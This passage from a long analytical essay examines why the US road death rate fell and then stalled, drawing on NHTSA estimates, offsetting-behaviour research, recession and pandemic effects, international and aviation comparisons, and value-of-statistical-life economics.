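NHTSA's later press release, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, extends the estimate to more than 860,000 deaths prevented between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019. It credits federal standards with all of them. But one of the studies behind it, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane's *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (2024), attributes 63 per cent of the benefits to federal requirements and the rest to equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily.

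These estimates make it possible to divide the fall in the overall death rate in the same way. Adding the lives saved in a year to the actual deaths gives the number who would have died if vehicles still had 1960 equipment and nobody wore a belt. Dividing that number by miles driven gives a death rate that reflects everything except vehicle equipment and belts. This rate fell from 3.64 per 100 million miles in 1980 to 2.34 in 2000, and was the same in 2019.

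| Period | Actual fall per year | From vehicle equipment and belts | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–80 | 2.1% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 1980–2000 | 3.9% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 2000–19 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The contribution of vehicles did not slow after 2000, although the death rate was by then less than half its 1980 level. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each further percentage cut is harder to achieve as a risk gets smaller. The result does not depend on accepting NHTSA's estimates in full, which matters because the agency was assessing its own rules. If equipment saved only half as many lives each year as NHTSA estimates, its contribution would be 1.0 per cent a year in 1980–2000 and 1.1 per cent in 2000–19.

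The 2019 figure comes from the newer study and the others from the older one, which could distort the comparison. But the two studies are consistent. Their totals imply an average of about 35,000 lives saved a year between 2013 and 2019, close to what a steady rise from 27,621 to 40,000 would give.

The middle column combines the effects of new equipment with those of wider use of old equipment. Between 1984 and 1988 the number of lives saved each year rose from about 4,800 to about 11,300, mainly because new state laws led millions of people to buckle belts that their cars already had. The argument from diminishing gains is right about belts. The increase was largely a one-time gain, because belt use can't rise above 100 per cent and NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2019* puts it at 90.7 per cent. NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2015 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2016) estimates that belts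 saved 13,941 people in 2015 and would have saved another 2,804, about 8 per cent of that year's road deaths, if everyone had worn one.

New equipment has so far made up for this. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid, saved 896 lives in 2011 and 1,949 in 2015, according to NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011-2015*. Only about a fifth of the cars and light trucks on the road had it in 2012. Another NHTSA study, reported in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, found that a car of model year 2000, driven as new, had a 30 per cent chance of crashing in 100,000 miles, compared with 25 per cent for a 2008 model. Old cars stay on the road for many years, so much of the effect of one decade's engineering on the death rate appears only in the next decade.

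### Peltzman and the response of drivers

If drivers take more risks in safer cars, NHTSA's estimates are too high. Peltzman (1975) gave the classic statement of this view in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*. The first federal standards, which applied to cars built from 1968, required equipment such as seat belts, padded dashboards and energy-absorbing steering columns. These made a crash less harmful to the driver, so economic theory predicts that drivers would be less careful to avoid one. Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without the equipment and compared this with the actual rate. As he recalls in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, the comparison showed no benefit, because any lives saved inside cars were offset by extra deaths among people outside them.

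His defenders add that roads were getting safer before the government intervened. The blog Cafe Hayek (2006) attributes this to buyers wanting safer cars as their incomes rose. The long trend supports them, since the death rate per mile fell by four fifths between 1920 and 1960 without federal vehicle standards. The years around 1966, when Congress passed the law that authorised the standards, fit their argument less well, because the rate rose in the five years before and fell by 41 per cent in the ten years after.

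But the standards explain little of that fall either. By Kahane's count, vehicle equipment prevented only 7 per cent of potential deaths among car and light-truck occupants in 1974, because most cars were still old and few people wore belts. An effect that small is hard to find in national totals, so Peltzman's failure to find one in 1975 is weak evidence of what belts and air bags did later, when most cars had them and most people buckled up.

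Later studies disagreed about how much drivers responded. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies in which belts and the required designs had substantially reduced occupant deaths. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no response. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some response but concluded that the engineering effects were far larger. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, thought the response was important, though their estimates of it were imprecise. Most tests have found at least some response, according to Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), but the tests used aggregate data, which can't show how individual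 drivers behaved.

The most convincing example of driver response is antilock brakes. They clearly work better than ordinary brakes on a test track, yet Oster and Strong describe their effect on real roads as marginal at best, since drivers who have them tend to go faster, brake later and venture out in worse conditions. Drivers can feel good brakes working, but they are less likely to drive faster because of an energy-absorbing steering column, which most people have probably never thought about. It is therefore plausible that drivers offset part of the benefit of some equipment, but not that they offset the whole benefit of all of it. In the table above, any such response would appear under "everything else", and it may be one reason that column stopped improving.

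### The fall of 2008–12

Road deaths fell 21 per cent, from 41,259 in 2007 to 32,479 in 2011, while Americans drove only 2 per cent less. *Identification of Factors Contributing to the Decline of Traffic Fatalities* (Blower, Flannagan and colleagues, 2020), a national study for state highway officials, found that the main cause was the recession that began in December 2007. The study fitted statistical models to yearly figures for every state from 2001 to 2012, using unemployment, income, alcohol consumption, traffic laws, road spending and the age of vehicles to predict deaths. Economic factors accounted for between 73 and 80 per cent of the fall in 2008–12, depending on the model. Safer vehicles accounted for 10 to 13 per cent, stricter laws for 1 to 3 per cent, and state spending on safety for 2 per cent at most.

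Blower and colleagues suggest that the recession made each mile safer, rather than only reducing the number of miles, because it took the riskiest drivers off the road. Unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 rose from 10.6 to 16.7 per cent, and this alone produced about half of the economic effect in their models. People under 26 had made up about 28 per cent of road deaths but accounted for nearly 48 per cent of the drop.

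The exact shares are somewhat uncertain. The "economic" group includes beer consumption and the proportion of driving in rural areas, which are not purely economic. Lower household income reduces deaths in one model and increases them in another. The models include vehicle safety only as the share of vehicles built since 1991, which barely changed, from 95.8 to 97.1 per cent, and can't reflect the spread of stability control or side air bags. As a rough check, NHTSA's estimates of lives saved imply that vehicles and belts accounted for about 18 per cent of the fall in the death rate between 2007 and 2011. The recession still appears to be the main cause, probably accounting for around three quarters of the fall.

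The recession and recovery also explain why progress seemed to stop so abruptly after 2010. The rate for everything except vehicles and belts fell from 2.36 in 2007 to 1.98 in 2011, then rose to 2.34 by 2019. Vehicles kept improving throughout, but the recession exaggerated the progress made in the first decade of the century, and the recovery hid some of the progress made in the second.

### The rise after 2014 and the pandemic

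The death rate rose from its record low of 1.08 in 2014 to 1.11 in 2019. The Congressional Research Service (2020) notes that some people took the earlier fall as proof that safety programmes were working, but deaths rose again as the economy grew. That is good evidence that the economy is a cause, but not that it is the only one. NHTSA pointed out that deaths fell in each of the three years to 2019 while the economy kept growing.

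Drinking and unbelted driving are poor explanations for the death rate in the years before 2020. Belt use was higher in 2019 than in 2012, and deaths in crashes involving drunk drivers fell by 5.3 per cent in 2019.

Pedestrian deaths and larger vehicles are better candidates. Pedestrian and cyclist deaths had reached a thirty-year high by the end of the decade, and the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety: Issues for Congress* links the increase to the growing number of SUVs. Air bags and seat belts do not protect people on foot. Between 2000 and 2011, deaths of people in cars and light trucks had already fallen by 39 per cent per mile of traffic, while all other road deaths, mostly of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, had risen by about 7 per cent.

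There is also strong evidence that heavier vehicles endanger people in lighter ones. NHTSA found that in fatal head-on crashes between a car and a light truck in 2019, people in the car died 2.9 times as often as people in the truck. The evidence that bigger vehicles caused most of the rise in pedestrian deaths is weaker. Vehicles got bigger as those deaths rose, but other trends coincided with the rise too, and Kahane's estimates leave out changes in the mix of vehicles.

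In 2020 Americans drove 11 per cent less than in 2019, but 7 per cent more of them died on the roads. At the 2019 rate there would have been about 32,400 deaths instead of 39,007. Cars and roads can't have become a fifth more dangerous in a year, so the cause must be who was driving and how. Cautious people may have stayed at home, leaving risky drivers as a larger share of the traffic, the reverse of what happens in a recession. That can't fully explain the increase, because the rate rose further in 2021, to 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles, when traffic was back to about 96 per cent of its 2019 level. Some people must have been driving worse, and NHTSA described an increase in risky driving during the pandemic in 2020.

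It is harder to establish which risks grew most, because the records differ in quality. Seat belt use is the best documented, since police usually record whether a victim wore a belt and NHTSA has measured how much protection belts give. For alcohol, Oster and Strong note that test results exist for only about 40 per cent of the drivers, pedestrians and cyclists in the federal database of fatal crashes, and that officials estimate the rest statistically. Police can often estimate whether a driver was over the speed limit, but not whether the crash would have happened at a lower speed.

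### The recovery to 2026

Deaths have fallen in every quarter since the spring of 2022, compared with the same quarter a year before. NHTSA estimates that 36,640 people died in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. That is 6.7 per cent fewer deaths than in 2024, and the rate would be the second lowest since the present database began in 1975. From 2021 to 2025 the rate fell by 5.7 per cent a year, faster than in 1920–40. Most of this fall only reversed the rise during the pandemic, since the rate in 2019 was already 1.11.

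The 2025 figures suggest that driving has become less reckless. In NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026), deaths of unbelted occupants fell by 13 per cent and deaths in speeding-related crashes by 11 per cent, while deaths overall fell by 6.7 per cent. Pedestrian deaths fell by 8 per cent, but cyclist deaths rose by 4 per cent. Deaths in passenger vehicles less than ten years old fell by 12 per cent. Better equipment could explain this, but so could people keeping their old cars for longer.

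NHTSA estimates that 16,750 people died in traffic crashes in the first half of 2026, down from 17,175 a year earlier, although Americans drove 0.8 per cent more. The half-year rate was 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, but the full-year rate will probably be higher, as it was in 2025. If the second half improves by the same proportion as the first, the year will end at about 1.07, just below the record low of 2014. However, nearly all of the improvement came in the first quarter, and deaths fell by only 0.2 per cent in the second.

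### Technology, behaviour and policy since 2000

Vehicle equipment and seat belts alone would have cut the death rate from 1.53 in 2000 to about 1.11 in 2019, which matches the actual rate. If other factors had also kept improving as they did between 1980 and 2000, the 2019 rate would have been about 0.73. The slowdown up to 2019 therefore came entirely from those other factors. In 2020, the change in driving reversed more than half of the improvement since 2000.

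Behaviour explains only part of that shortfall. "Everything else" also covers roads and trauma care, which are technologies too, and vehicle size, which depends on what people buy and what the law allows. Roads and medicine are unlikely to have got worse, so other things must have deteriorated enough to cancel any improvement in them. Better policy could have prevented more deaths. Blower and colleagues found that stricter drink-driving laws reduced deaths even during the recession, and several other rich countries have reached lower death rates with similar cars.

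The non-vehicle part of the risk was about 16 per cent lower in 2011 than in 2019, so it had not reached a floor either. The recession showed that a change in who drives can cut the death rate quickly without any new invention.

NHTSA's estimates begin in 1960, so we don't know how much technology contributed to the much larger fall of 1920–40. Windscreen wipers, four-wheel brakes and turn signals became standard safety features between 1921 and 1938. In the same years, many Americans were new drivers gaining experience. The contrast between the two periods may therefore be due as much to how quickly people learned to drive as to how quickly cars improved.

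## Whether progress slows near zero: evidence from other countries and aviation

If a low death rate is hard to reduce, progress should be slowest in the safest countries. In 2000 Norway's roads were slightly more dangerous per mile than America's. By 2024 Norway's death rate had fallen by 82 per cent, to about a quarter of the American rate, and it was still falling as fast as at the start of the century. Britain and Sweden also have death rates far below America's, but their progress has slowed since about 2010. The risk of dying on an airline flight has roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s.

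### A limit, a floor and diminishing returns

The limit at zero restricts only the absolute falls, but a floor would slow the percentage fall too. Suppose that road deaths have a floor of c, and that each year engineers and governments remove a fixed share k of the risk above it. The percentage fall in the whole rate R is then

fall per year = k × (R − c) ÷ R

If k is 7 per cent and the floor is 2, the rate falls by 5.6 per cent a year when it is 10, by 3.5 per cent when it is 4 and by 1.4 per cent when it is 2.5.

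Under diminishing returns to effort, each further cut of the same percentage takes more money, ingenuity or political will than the last. Any level above zero can still be reached, but progress slows unless people put in more effort. A steady percentage fall is good evidence that no floor is near, but it is weaker evidence against diminishing returns, because a country may be putting in more and more effort to keep up the same rate of decline.

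### Exponential models of road risk

The standard model in road-safety research has no floor. The Dutch researcher Siem Oppe developed it around 1990, and it treats deaths as the product of distance driven and risk per unit of distance. Distance follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Risk falls exponentially:

R(t) = R₀ × e^(−kt)

where R₀ is the risk at the start, t is the number of years since then and k is a constant pace. Deaths rise as long as traffic grows faster than k, and they start to fall once traffic growth drops below k. In most rich countries this happened around 1970. Oppe concluded that the peak in deaths needed no special explanation, since it followed from two stable trends.

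Brüde and Elvik (2015), in *The turning point in the number of traffic fatalities*, objected that Oppe had fitted his curves to years on both sides of the peak. Any reasonable curve fitted that way will have a peak, so his model could not have failed to show one. They fitted trends only to the years before the peak in six countries and checked what those trends predicted. Norway's trends implied a peak of 611 deaths in 1985, but the actual peak was 560 deaths in 1970. Sweden's implied 134 deaths in 2012, when the actual number was 286. The trends before the peak in Britain and the United States gave no sign that one was coming.

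| Country | Year of peak | Fall in risk per year before the peak | Fall in risk per year after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1971 | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Great Britain | 1966 | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| Netherlands | 1972 | 4.6% | 6.1% |
| Norway | 1970 | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| Sweden | 1966 | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| United States | 1972 | 1.9% | 3.3% |

In four of the six countries, risk fell faster after the peak, even though it was already lower by then. The decline clearly slowed only in Sweden, and the change in Denmark is small enough to be chance. If low risks are harder to reduce, other factors more than offset that difficulty in most of these countries for about forty years.

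The results also show that exponential trends are a poor basis for forecasts. An exponential curve can fit several decades very well, but k can change, and in Norway it nearly doubled. Brüde and Elvik suspect that policy caused many of the changes, but say that measuring its contribution rigorously is difficult, if not impossible. Britain, for example, introduced a legal alcohol limit for drivers in 1967, and Denmark imposed speed limits during the energy crisis of 1973–74. Elvik was still asking how much of the fall policy explained in *Why is it so difficult to explain the decline in traffic fatalities?* (2016), after deaths in many countries had dropped by about 80 per cent from their peak.

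### Rich countries since 2000

International comparisons usually give deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres. One death per billion vehicle-kilometres equals 0.16 per 100 million vehicle-miles, so the American rate of 1.19 in 2024 becomes 7.4.

In 2000 the United States had a typical road death rate per kilometre for a rich country. A chart in the National Academies' *Tackling the Road Safety Crisis* (2024) shows that most of the ten countries it covers had between 8 and 12 deaths per billion kilometres that year, though France had 16. By 2021 the American rate was about 8 and the other nine were between 2 and 5. The newest comparison, in the International Transport Forum's *Road Safety Annual Report 2025* (2025), covers 22 countries in 2024 or 2023, with rates from 1.9 in Norway to 7.8 in Czechia and the United States.

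The table below combines Brüde and Elvik's data for 2000 and 2010 with the latest figures for deaths and traffic. The pace is calculated with the same logarithmic formula as for the American windows.

| Country | Deaths per billion km, 2000 | 2010 | 2024 | Change per year, 2000–10 | Change per year, 2010–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 10.5 | 5.1 | 1.9 | −7.1% | −7.1% |
| Denmark | 10.7 | 5.0 | 2.9 (2023) | −7.6% | −4.2% |
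| Sweden | 8.1 | 3.2 | 2.6 | −9.2% | −1.6% |
| Great Britain | 7.3 | 3.8 | 3.0 | −6.6% | −1.8% |
| United States | 9.5 | 6.9 | 7.4 | −3.2% | +0.5% |

Norway's rate fell faster over these twenty-four years than America's did between 1920 and 1940, though it started at less than a tenth of America's 1920 level. Some of this is luck, because only 87 people died on Norwegian roads in 2024. If the period ends in 2023, when 110 died, the rate still fell quickly, by 5.8 per cent a year since 2010.

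Norway had also seemed to stall before. A report from its Institute of Transport Economics (2005) recalls concern that deaths had stopped falling, which appeared to be true from 1996 to 2003. Between those two years the death rate fell by just 0.7 per cent a year, the same as in the United States in 2000–20. It was then about 8 per billion kilometres, and it has since fallen by three quarters. (The stall was partly an accident of dates, since 1996 was an unusually good year. Measured from 1997, the pace was 3.4 per cent.)

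The idea that the United States slowed because it had less left to gain fits older data better than recent data. In 1975 its death rate was less than half that of 15 other rich countries taken together. By 2007 most of the 16 countries had between 6 and 10 deaths per billion kilometres and appeared to be converging. But the National Academies found in 2011 that recent data no longer fitted this explanation. Britain, Sweden, Norway and several others had rates close to or below America's in 1997, and all of them improved by a larger percentage than America did over the next ten years. Across the 16 countries, the rate in 1997 accounted for only 28 per cent of the variation in how fast each country improved. Norway, Sweden and Denmark are now at less than half the lower end of the 2007 range, which is even harder to reconcile with convergence.

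Any floor shared by all rich countries must therefore be below 1.9 deaths per billion kilometres, or about 0.3 per 100 million miles. The United States could have a higher floor of its own because its towns developed around the car and its people drive long distances, but the National Academies point out that Australia and Canada are similar in these respects and that the American rate is 1.5 to 2 times theirs. Some American states have also done much better than the country as a whole. In 2008 Massachusetts, Rhode Island, Minnesota and New Jersey had lower rates than any of the 15 other countries. In 2024, 39,254 people died on American roads. About 15,700 would have died at Britain's rate that year, and about 10,100 at Norway's.

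The slowdown after 2010 in Sweden and Britain is better evidence for the argument from diminishing gains, since both had low death rates by then. But progress slowed at about the same time in the United States, where the rate was about twice as high. If each country slowed because it was nearing a minimum death rate, all three would have had to near different minimums at the same time. A shared cause seems more likely. The recession is one candidate because it made the years just before 2010 look unusually good in the United States and may have done the same elsewhere.

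### Britain since 1950

Britain has the longest record of fast progress among the large countries compared here. According to Our World in Data's *How Britain built some of the world’s safest roads* (2025), deaths per billion miles have fallen 22-fold since 1950, from 111 to about 5. Brüde and Elvik's data show a fall of about 32-fold by 2024. The difference is probably because Our World in Data included miles travelled by bicycle. Its rate implies about 45 billion miles of travel in 1950, while Brüde and Elvik give 33 billion for motor vehicles alone.

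| Period | Deaths per billion km at start | At end | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 94.4 | 62.1 | 4.2% |
| 1960–70 | 62.1 | 37.4 | 5.1% |
| 1970–80 | 37.4 | 21.9 | 5.4% |
| 1980–90 | 21.9 | 12.7 | 5.4% |
| 1990–2000 | 12.7 | 7.3 | 5.5% |
| 2000–10 | 7.3 | 3.8 | 6.6% |
| 2010–24 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 1.8% |

The risk fell by 96 per cent over sixty years. The percentage fall per decade never got smaller, but the absolute fall shrank from 32 deaths per billion kilometres during the 1950s to 3.5 during the 2000s.

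No single measure could have sustained this progress, because the effect of each levelled off as it spread, but another was usually on the way. The first motorway opened in 1958, and from 1966 drivers had to give way to vehicles already on a roundabout. Breathalysers arrived with the alcohol limit in 1967. Drink-driving crashes killed 1,640 people that year and now kill about 300 a year. Front seat belts became compulsory in 1983, and in the late 1990s published crash-test ratings gave manufacturers a reason to compete on safety. Around the same time, the government began to introduce 20-mph zones near schools.

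Progress since 2010 has been much slower. In the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025), the death rate for 2024 is only 15 per cent below that of 2014. But the table makes the break look sharper than it was. The rate fell by 3.2 per cent a year from 2000 to 2007, then by 14 per cent a year from 2007 to 2010, during and just after the recession. The average annual fall over 2000–24 was 3.8 per cent, which is smaller than in any decade from 1950 to 2000 but well above the 1.8 per cent in the last row. The slowdown may have begun before the recession.

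Britain's latest figures are mixed. TRL (2026), a transport research company, reports that 1,538 people died in 2025, 4 per cent fewer than in 2024. This was the lowest number on record outside the pandemic years, according to Highways Magazine. The Department for Transport puts motor traffic at 342.6 billion miles, which makes the death rate 2.8 per billion kilometres, about 6 per cent lower than a year earlier. But the number of people killed or seriously injured rose. Under its new strategy, the government aims to cut that number by 65 per cent by 2035, according to UKROEd's *DfT data highlights role for driver education under new strategy*. To meet that target, the number would have to fall by about 10 per cent a year, faster than Britain's death rate has fallen in any decade since 1950.

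Britain's motorways are already far safer than its other roads. In 2023 they had 1.2 deaths per billion miles, compared with 4.9 on urban roads and 6.5 on rural ones. Motorways have no pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming traffic, so their design can't simply be copied on other roads. But they show that ordinary drivers in ordinary cars can travel at high speed with about a quarter of the average risk.

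### Airline deaths per boarding

Commercial flying started from a lower risk than driving and has kept getting safer. In a 2024 paper, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated the chance that a passenger boarding a flight anywhere in the world will die in an accident or attack. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* lists their results, and the last two columns below are calculated from them. The pace is measured from the middle of one period to the middle of the next.

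| Period | One death per | Deaths per billion boardings | Fall per year since previous period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 boardings | 2,857 | – |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 1,333 | 7.6% |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 769 | 5.5% |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 370 | 7.3% |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 127 | 10.7% |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 73 | 7.3% |

The percentage fall in risk was about the same at the end as at the beginning, although the absolute fall shrank from about 1,500 deaths per billion boardings between the first two periods to 54 between the last two. Measured by absolute falls alone, progress in air safety had almost stopped. The risk keeps dropping by about 7 per cent a year, even though, as Barnett says, people might expect "some irreducible risk level we can't get below".

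The world average is only an indirect test of whether progress is slowing in the safest countries. Barnett and Reig Torra divide countries into three groups by their safety records. In the two safer groups, which include the United States, the European Union, China, India and Brazil, the risk of death per boarding in 2018–22 was about 1 in 80 million. In the remaining countries it was 36.5 times as high as in the safest group. These figures imply that the least safe group had about 85 per cent of deaths but only roughly a seventh of boardings. The recent fall in the world average therefore depends mostly on airlines that are still catching up, and it shows that they are still far from any lower limit on risk.

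Where flying is safest, there are too few crashes to measure a trend reliably. The two safer groups had 153 passenger deaths in five years, 123 of them in the 2022 crash of a China Eastern flight. Without that crash, their risk would have been about 1 in 400 million instead of 1 in 80 million. IATA (2025), the airlines' trade association, reports that the fatality risk in North America was zero from 2020 to 2024. Then in January 2025 a passenger plane and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing more than 60 people (Fortune, 2025). Neither the five years without deaths nor the collision shows much about whether the underlying risk is still falling.

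Yearly figures for the whole world have the same problem. EASA's *IATA Annual Safety Report 2024*, a summary on the EU aviation regulator's website, lists one fatal accident in 2023 and seven in 2024, against a five-year average of five. If accidents happen independently at an average of five a year, chance alone will produce between one and nine in about 96 per cent of years. The jump in 2024 is therefore no sign that the trend has changed.

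The aviation data company Cirium counts 238 passengers killed in 2024, 175 of them in the crash of a Jeju Air flight on 29 December. Because one crash can account for most of a year's deaths, longer averages are more informative. Deaths averaged about 137 a year in the five years to 2024, compared with 304 in 2010–19 and 680 in 2000–09. The pandemic lowered the recent average by grounding many flights in 2020 and 2021, but Broderick, in *Aviation Safety Trends Improving Despite Challenging 2024*, reports that rolling averages of risk per flight were also still improving.

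Flying also carries risks other than crashes. Barnett and Reig Torra separately estimate that infections caught on planes led to about 4,760 Covid deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022, many times the number of passengers who died in crashes.

### The case for diminishing returns

Each life saved becomes more expensive as the risk falls, even if engineers can prevent a tenth of deaths as easily as before. In Norway, a device that prevents a tenth of road deaths would have saved about one life per billion kilometres in 2000, but only 0.19 in 2024. If the device costs the same to fit and use, each life saved now costs about five and a half times as much. A government with a fixed limit on spending per life saved will therefore reject some measures it would once have adopted, and progress will slow.

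Cheaper technology can offset this. Average-speed cameras on British roads became about fifteen times cheaper in fifteen years, while the death rate roughly halved, so each life a camera saved probably cost less at the end of the period than at the start. But remedies that are mostly construction work, such as rebuilding a junction, don't get cheaper so quickly.

Existing remedies may also work least well against the deaths that remain. In 29 countries with data from the International Transport Forum, deaths fell by 19 per cent among car occupants and 29 per cent among pedestrians between 2014 and 2024, but rose by 19 per cent among motorcyclists and moped riders. Air bags and stability control in cars do little for a rider who comes off a motorcycle. In Britain, motorcyclists made up 21 per cent of road deaths in 2024. Their death rate per mile was more than forty times that of car occupants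 and had fallen by only 7 per cent in ten years.

Slow progress is now common among rich countries. In the 34 countries other than the United States for which the Forum has data, total road deaths fell by only 12 per cent between 2014 and 2024. Just seven of the 35 are on course to meet the United Nations target of halving deaths by 2030. According to ETSC's *20th Annual Road Safety Performance Index (PIN Report)* (2026), deaths in the European Union have fallen by 15 per cent since 2019, but a steady path to halving them by 2030 would have required a fall of about 31 per cent by now. BITRE, the Australian government's transport research bureau, studied 21 countries and warned that progress was under threat because the benefits of past safety measures were slowing.

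The pattern across countries fits diminishing returns only partly. Lithuania, Latvia, South Korea and Poland cut deaths by between 41 and 54 per cent in ten years. Their roads were relatively dangerous at the start, so much of this was probably catching up. Deaths barely changed in Switzerland, which is one of the safest countries. But Norway, which had the lowest death rate per person, cut deaths by 41 per cent, and deaths rose by 38 per cent in Israel and by 20 per cent in the United States, where there was much more room to improve. Dutch deaths rose by 18 per cent. The Netherlands is hard to judge by deaths per vehicle-kilometre, because the measure includes cyclists' deaths but not the distance they ride.

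Airlines' success is evidence of what technology can do, but it may be hard to repeat on the roads because drivers and voters may not accept similar measures. Barnett credits airlines' safety to collision-avoidance systems, extensive training and the work of aviation regulators and accident investigators. A few manufacturers and airlines can put a new device or procedure into every cockpit, and professional pilots must use it. Road safety depends on hundreds of millions of private drivers, who choose their own cars, keep them for many years and sometimes drive drunk or too fast.

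But Norway's drivers are private citizens too, and their death rate has kept falling about as fast as the airlines'. Diminishing returns may well have slowed progress in Britain and Sweden once their rates fell below about 4 deaths per billion kilometres. They are a much less convincing explanation for the United States, where the rate stopped improving at about 7.

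## What a further reduction in risk is worth

A lifetime of 600,000 miles of driving led to an average of 0.153 deaths at the 1920 death rate and 0.065 at the 1940 rate, a fall of 0.088. It led to 0.0092 deaths at the 2000 rate and 0.0080 at the 2020 rate, a fall of about 0.0011. But Americans were about five times as rich in 2020 as in 1940, and richer people will pay more to avoid the same risk. If they will pay enough more, a small reduction in risk can be worth as much as a large one was when people were poorer.

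At 1920 driving rates, few people would have reached 600,000 miles. That distance takes fifty years at 12,000 miles a year, and the Federal Highway Administration's counts imply that the average vehicle covered only about 5,150 miles in 1920. The deaths also include passengers, pedestrians and cyclists, so 0.153 was not the driver's own chance of dying. The example keeps the distance fixed so that only the risk changes.

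### How economists price a small risk

In *The value of a statistical life*, Kniesner and Viscusi (2019) define that value as the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The current American value, for 2025, is $14.2 million, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, last updated March 2026). This figure describes what people pay for a slightly lower risk, and nobody would accept certain death in exchange for it.

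Most estimates come from wages, because dangerous jobs have to pay more to attract workers. In *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, Costa and Kahn (2003) compared the pay of men in industries with different death rates, allowing for differences in age, education, race, place and other factors. Among young men with a high-school education in 1980, each extra death per million hours worked was associated with an extra $5.35 an hour in pay, in 1990 dollars. Over a million hours, that adds up to $5.35 million for one extra death, which is the value of a statistical life. Other studies use purchases, such as how much more buyers pay for a safer product.

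The method has several weaknesses. It assumes that workers know how dangerous their jobs are and can easily move to safer ones. People who mind danger least tend to take the dangerous jobs, so their pay understates what other people would want for taking the same risk. Dangerous jobs also cause injuries, so some of the extra pay compensates for those rather than for the risk of death. When Costa and Kahn allowed for injuries, one of their estimates for 1980 dropped by about a quarter.

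Selective publication may be a bigger problem, since researchers are less likely to report a result that is negative or indistinguishable from zero. Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012), in *Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?*, found that correcting for this bias lowered the average value from wage studies by 70 to 80 per cent. The same correction would lower the department's $14.2 million to about $3 million or $4 million. Such errors matter less when comparing two periods, as long as they are about equally large in both.

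### How the value rises with income

Costa and Kahn used the same method on five censuses, which makes their study unusually useful for comparisons over time. They fitted the data both with pay itself and with its logarithm. The table gives their results in millions of 1990 dollars. The values for 1920 and 2000 are predictions from the trend.

| Year | Using pay | Using the logarithm of pay |
|---|---|---|
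| 1920 (predicted) | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 1940 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 1950 | 1.76 | 1.34 |
| 1960 | 2.09 | 1.66 |
| 1970 | 3.74 | 2.92 |
| 1980 | 5.35 | 4.25 |
| 2000 (predicted) | 8.72 | 6.18 |

(The 1970 figure of 3.74 is probably a misprint, because the regression behind it gives 3.47.)

The value rose four- or fivefold in forty years, faster than income. Costa and Kahn put the income elasticity, the percentage rise in the value for each 1 per cent rise in income per person, at 1.5 to 1.7. They think the true rise was probably larger, partly because compensation for injured workers became more generous, which reduced the extra pay employers had to offer for dangerous jobs. But they estimated the elasticity from only five data points. The 1960 estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero, and the margin of error on the elasticity of 1.5 runs from 0.9 to 2.1.

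Other researchers have found much lower elasticities. *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2002) reviewed more than 60 studies from ten countries and found an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.6. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) used surveys that ask people what they would pay, and found about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones. But Costa and Kahn cite a study of Taiwan between 1982 and 1997 that found 1.5 to 2.5.

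The two studies with high elasticities follow one country over time, while those with low elasticities combine results from many separate studies. Costa and Kahn say they do not know why the approaches give different results. Following one country suits a comparison of 1940 with 2020 better, but two studies are limited evidence.

### The two gains in dollars

The Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. According to Charles Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth*, US income per person grew by about 2 per cent a year between 1870 and 2007, a rate that multiplies income by about five in eighty years. Assuming that rate and an income of $65,000 per person in 2020, roughly GDP per person, income in 1940 was about $13,000 in 2020 dollars. Each gain is priced using the value of a statistical life at the end of its period, without discounting later years.

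On these assumptions, the 2000–20 gain was worth $13,200 over 600,000 miles, or about 2 cents a mile. Spread over fifty years, that is 0.4 per cent of income a year. The value of the 1920–40 gain depends on the elasticity.

| Income elasticity | Value of a statistical life in 1940 | Value of the 1920–40 gain | Share of 1940 income, per year | Multiple of the 2000–20 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $11.6 million | $1,020,000 | 157% | 77 |
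| 0.55 | $4.8 million | $421,000 | 65% | 32 |
| 1 | $2.3 million | $204,000 | 31% | 15 |
| 1.7 | $0.75 million | $66,000 | 10% | 5 |

The first row shows why a constant value makes no sense over such a long period, since nobody can spend 157 per cent of their income on safer roads. The other early values are probably too high as well, because they come from multiplying a price for small changes in risk by a large change. People would have run short of money before paying for the whole reduction.

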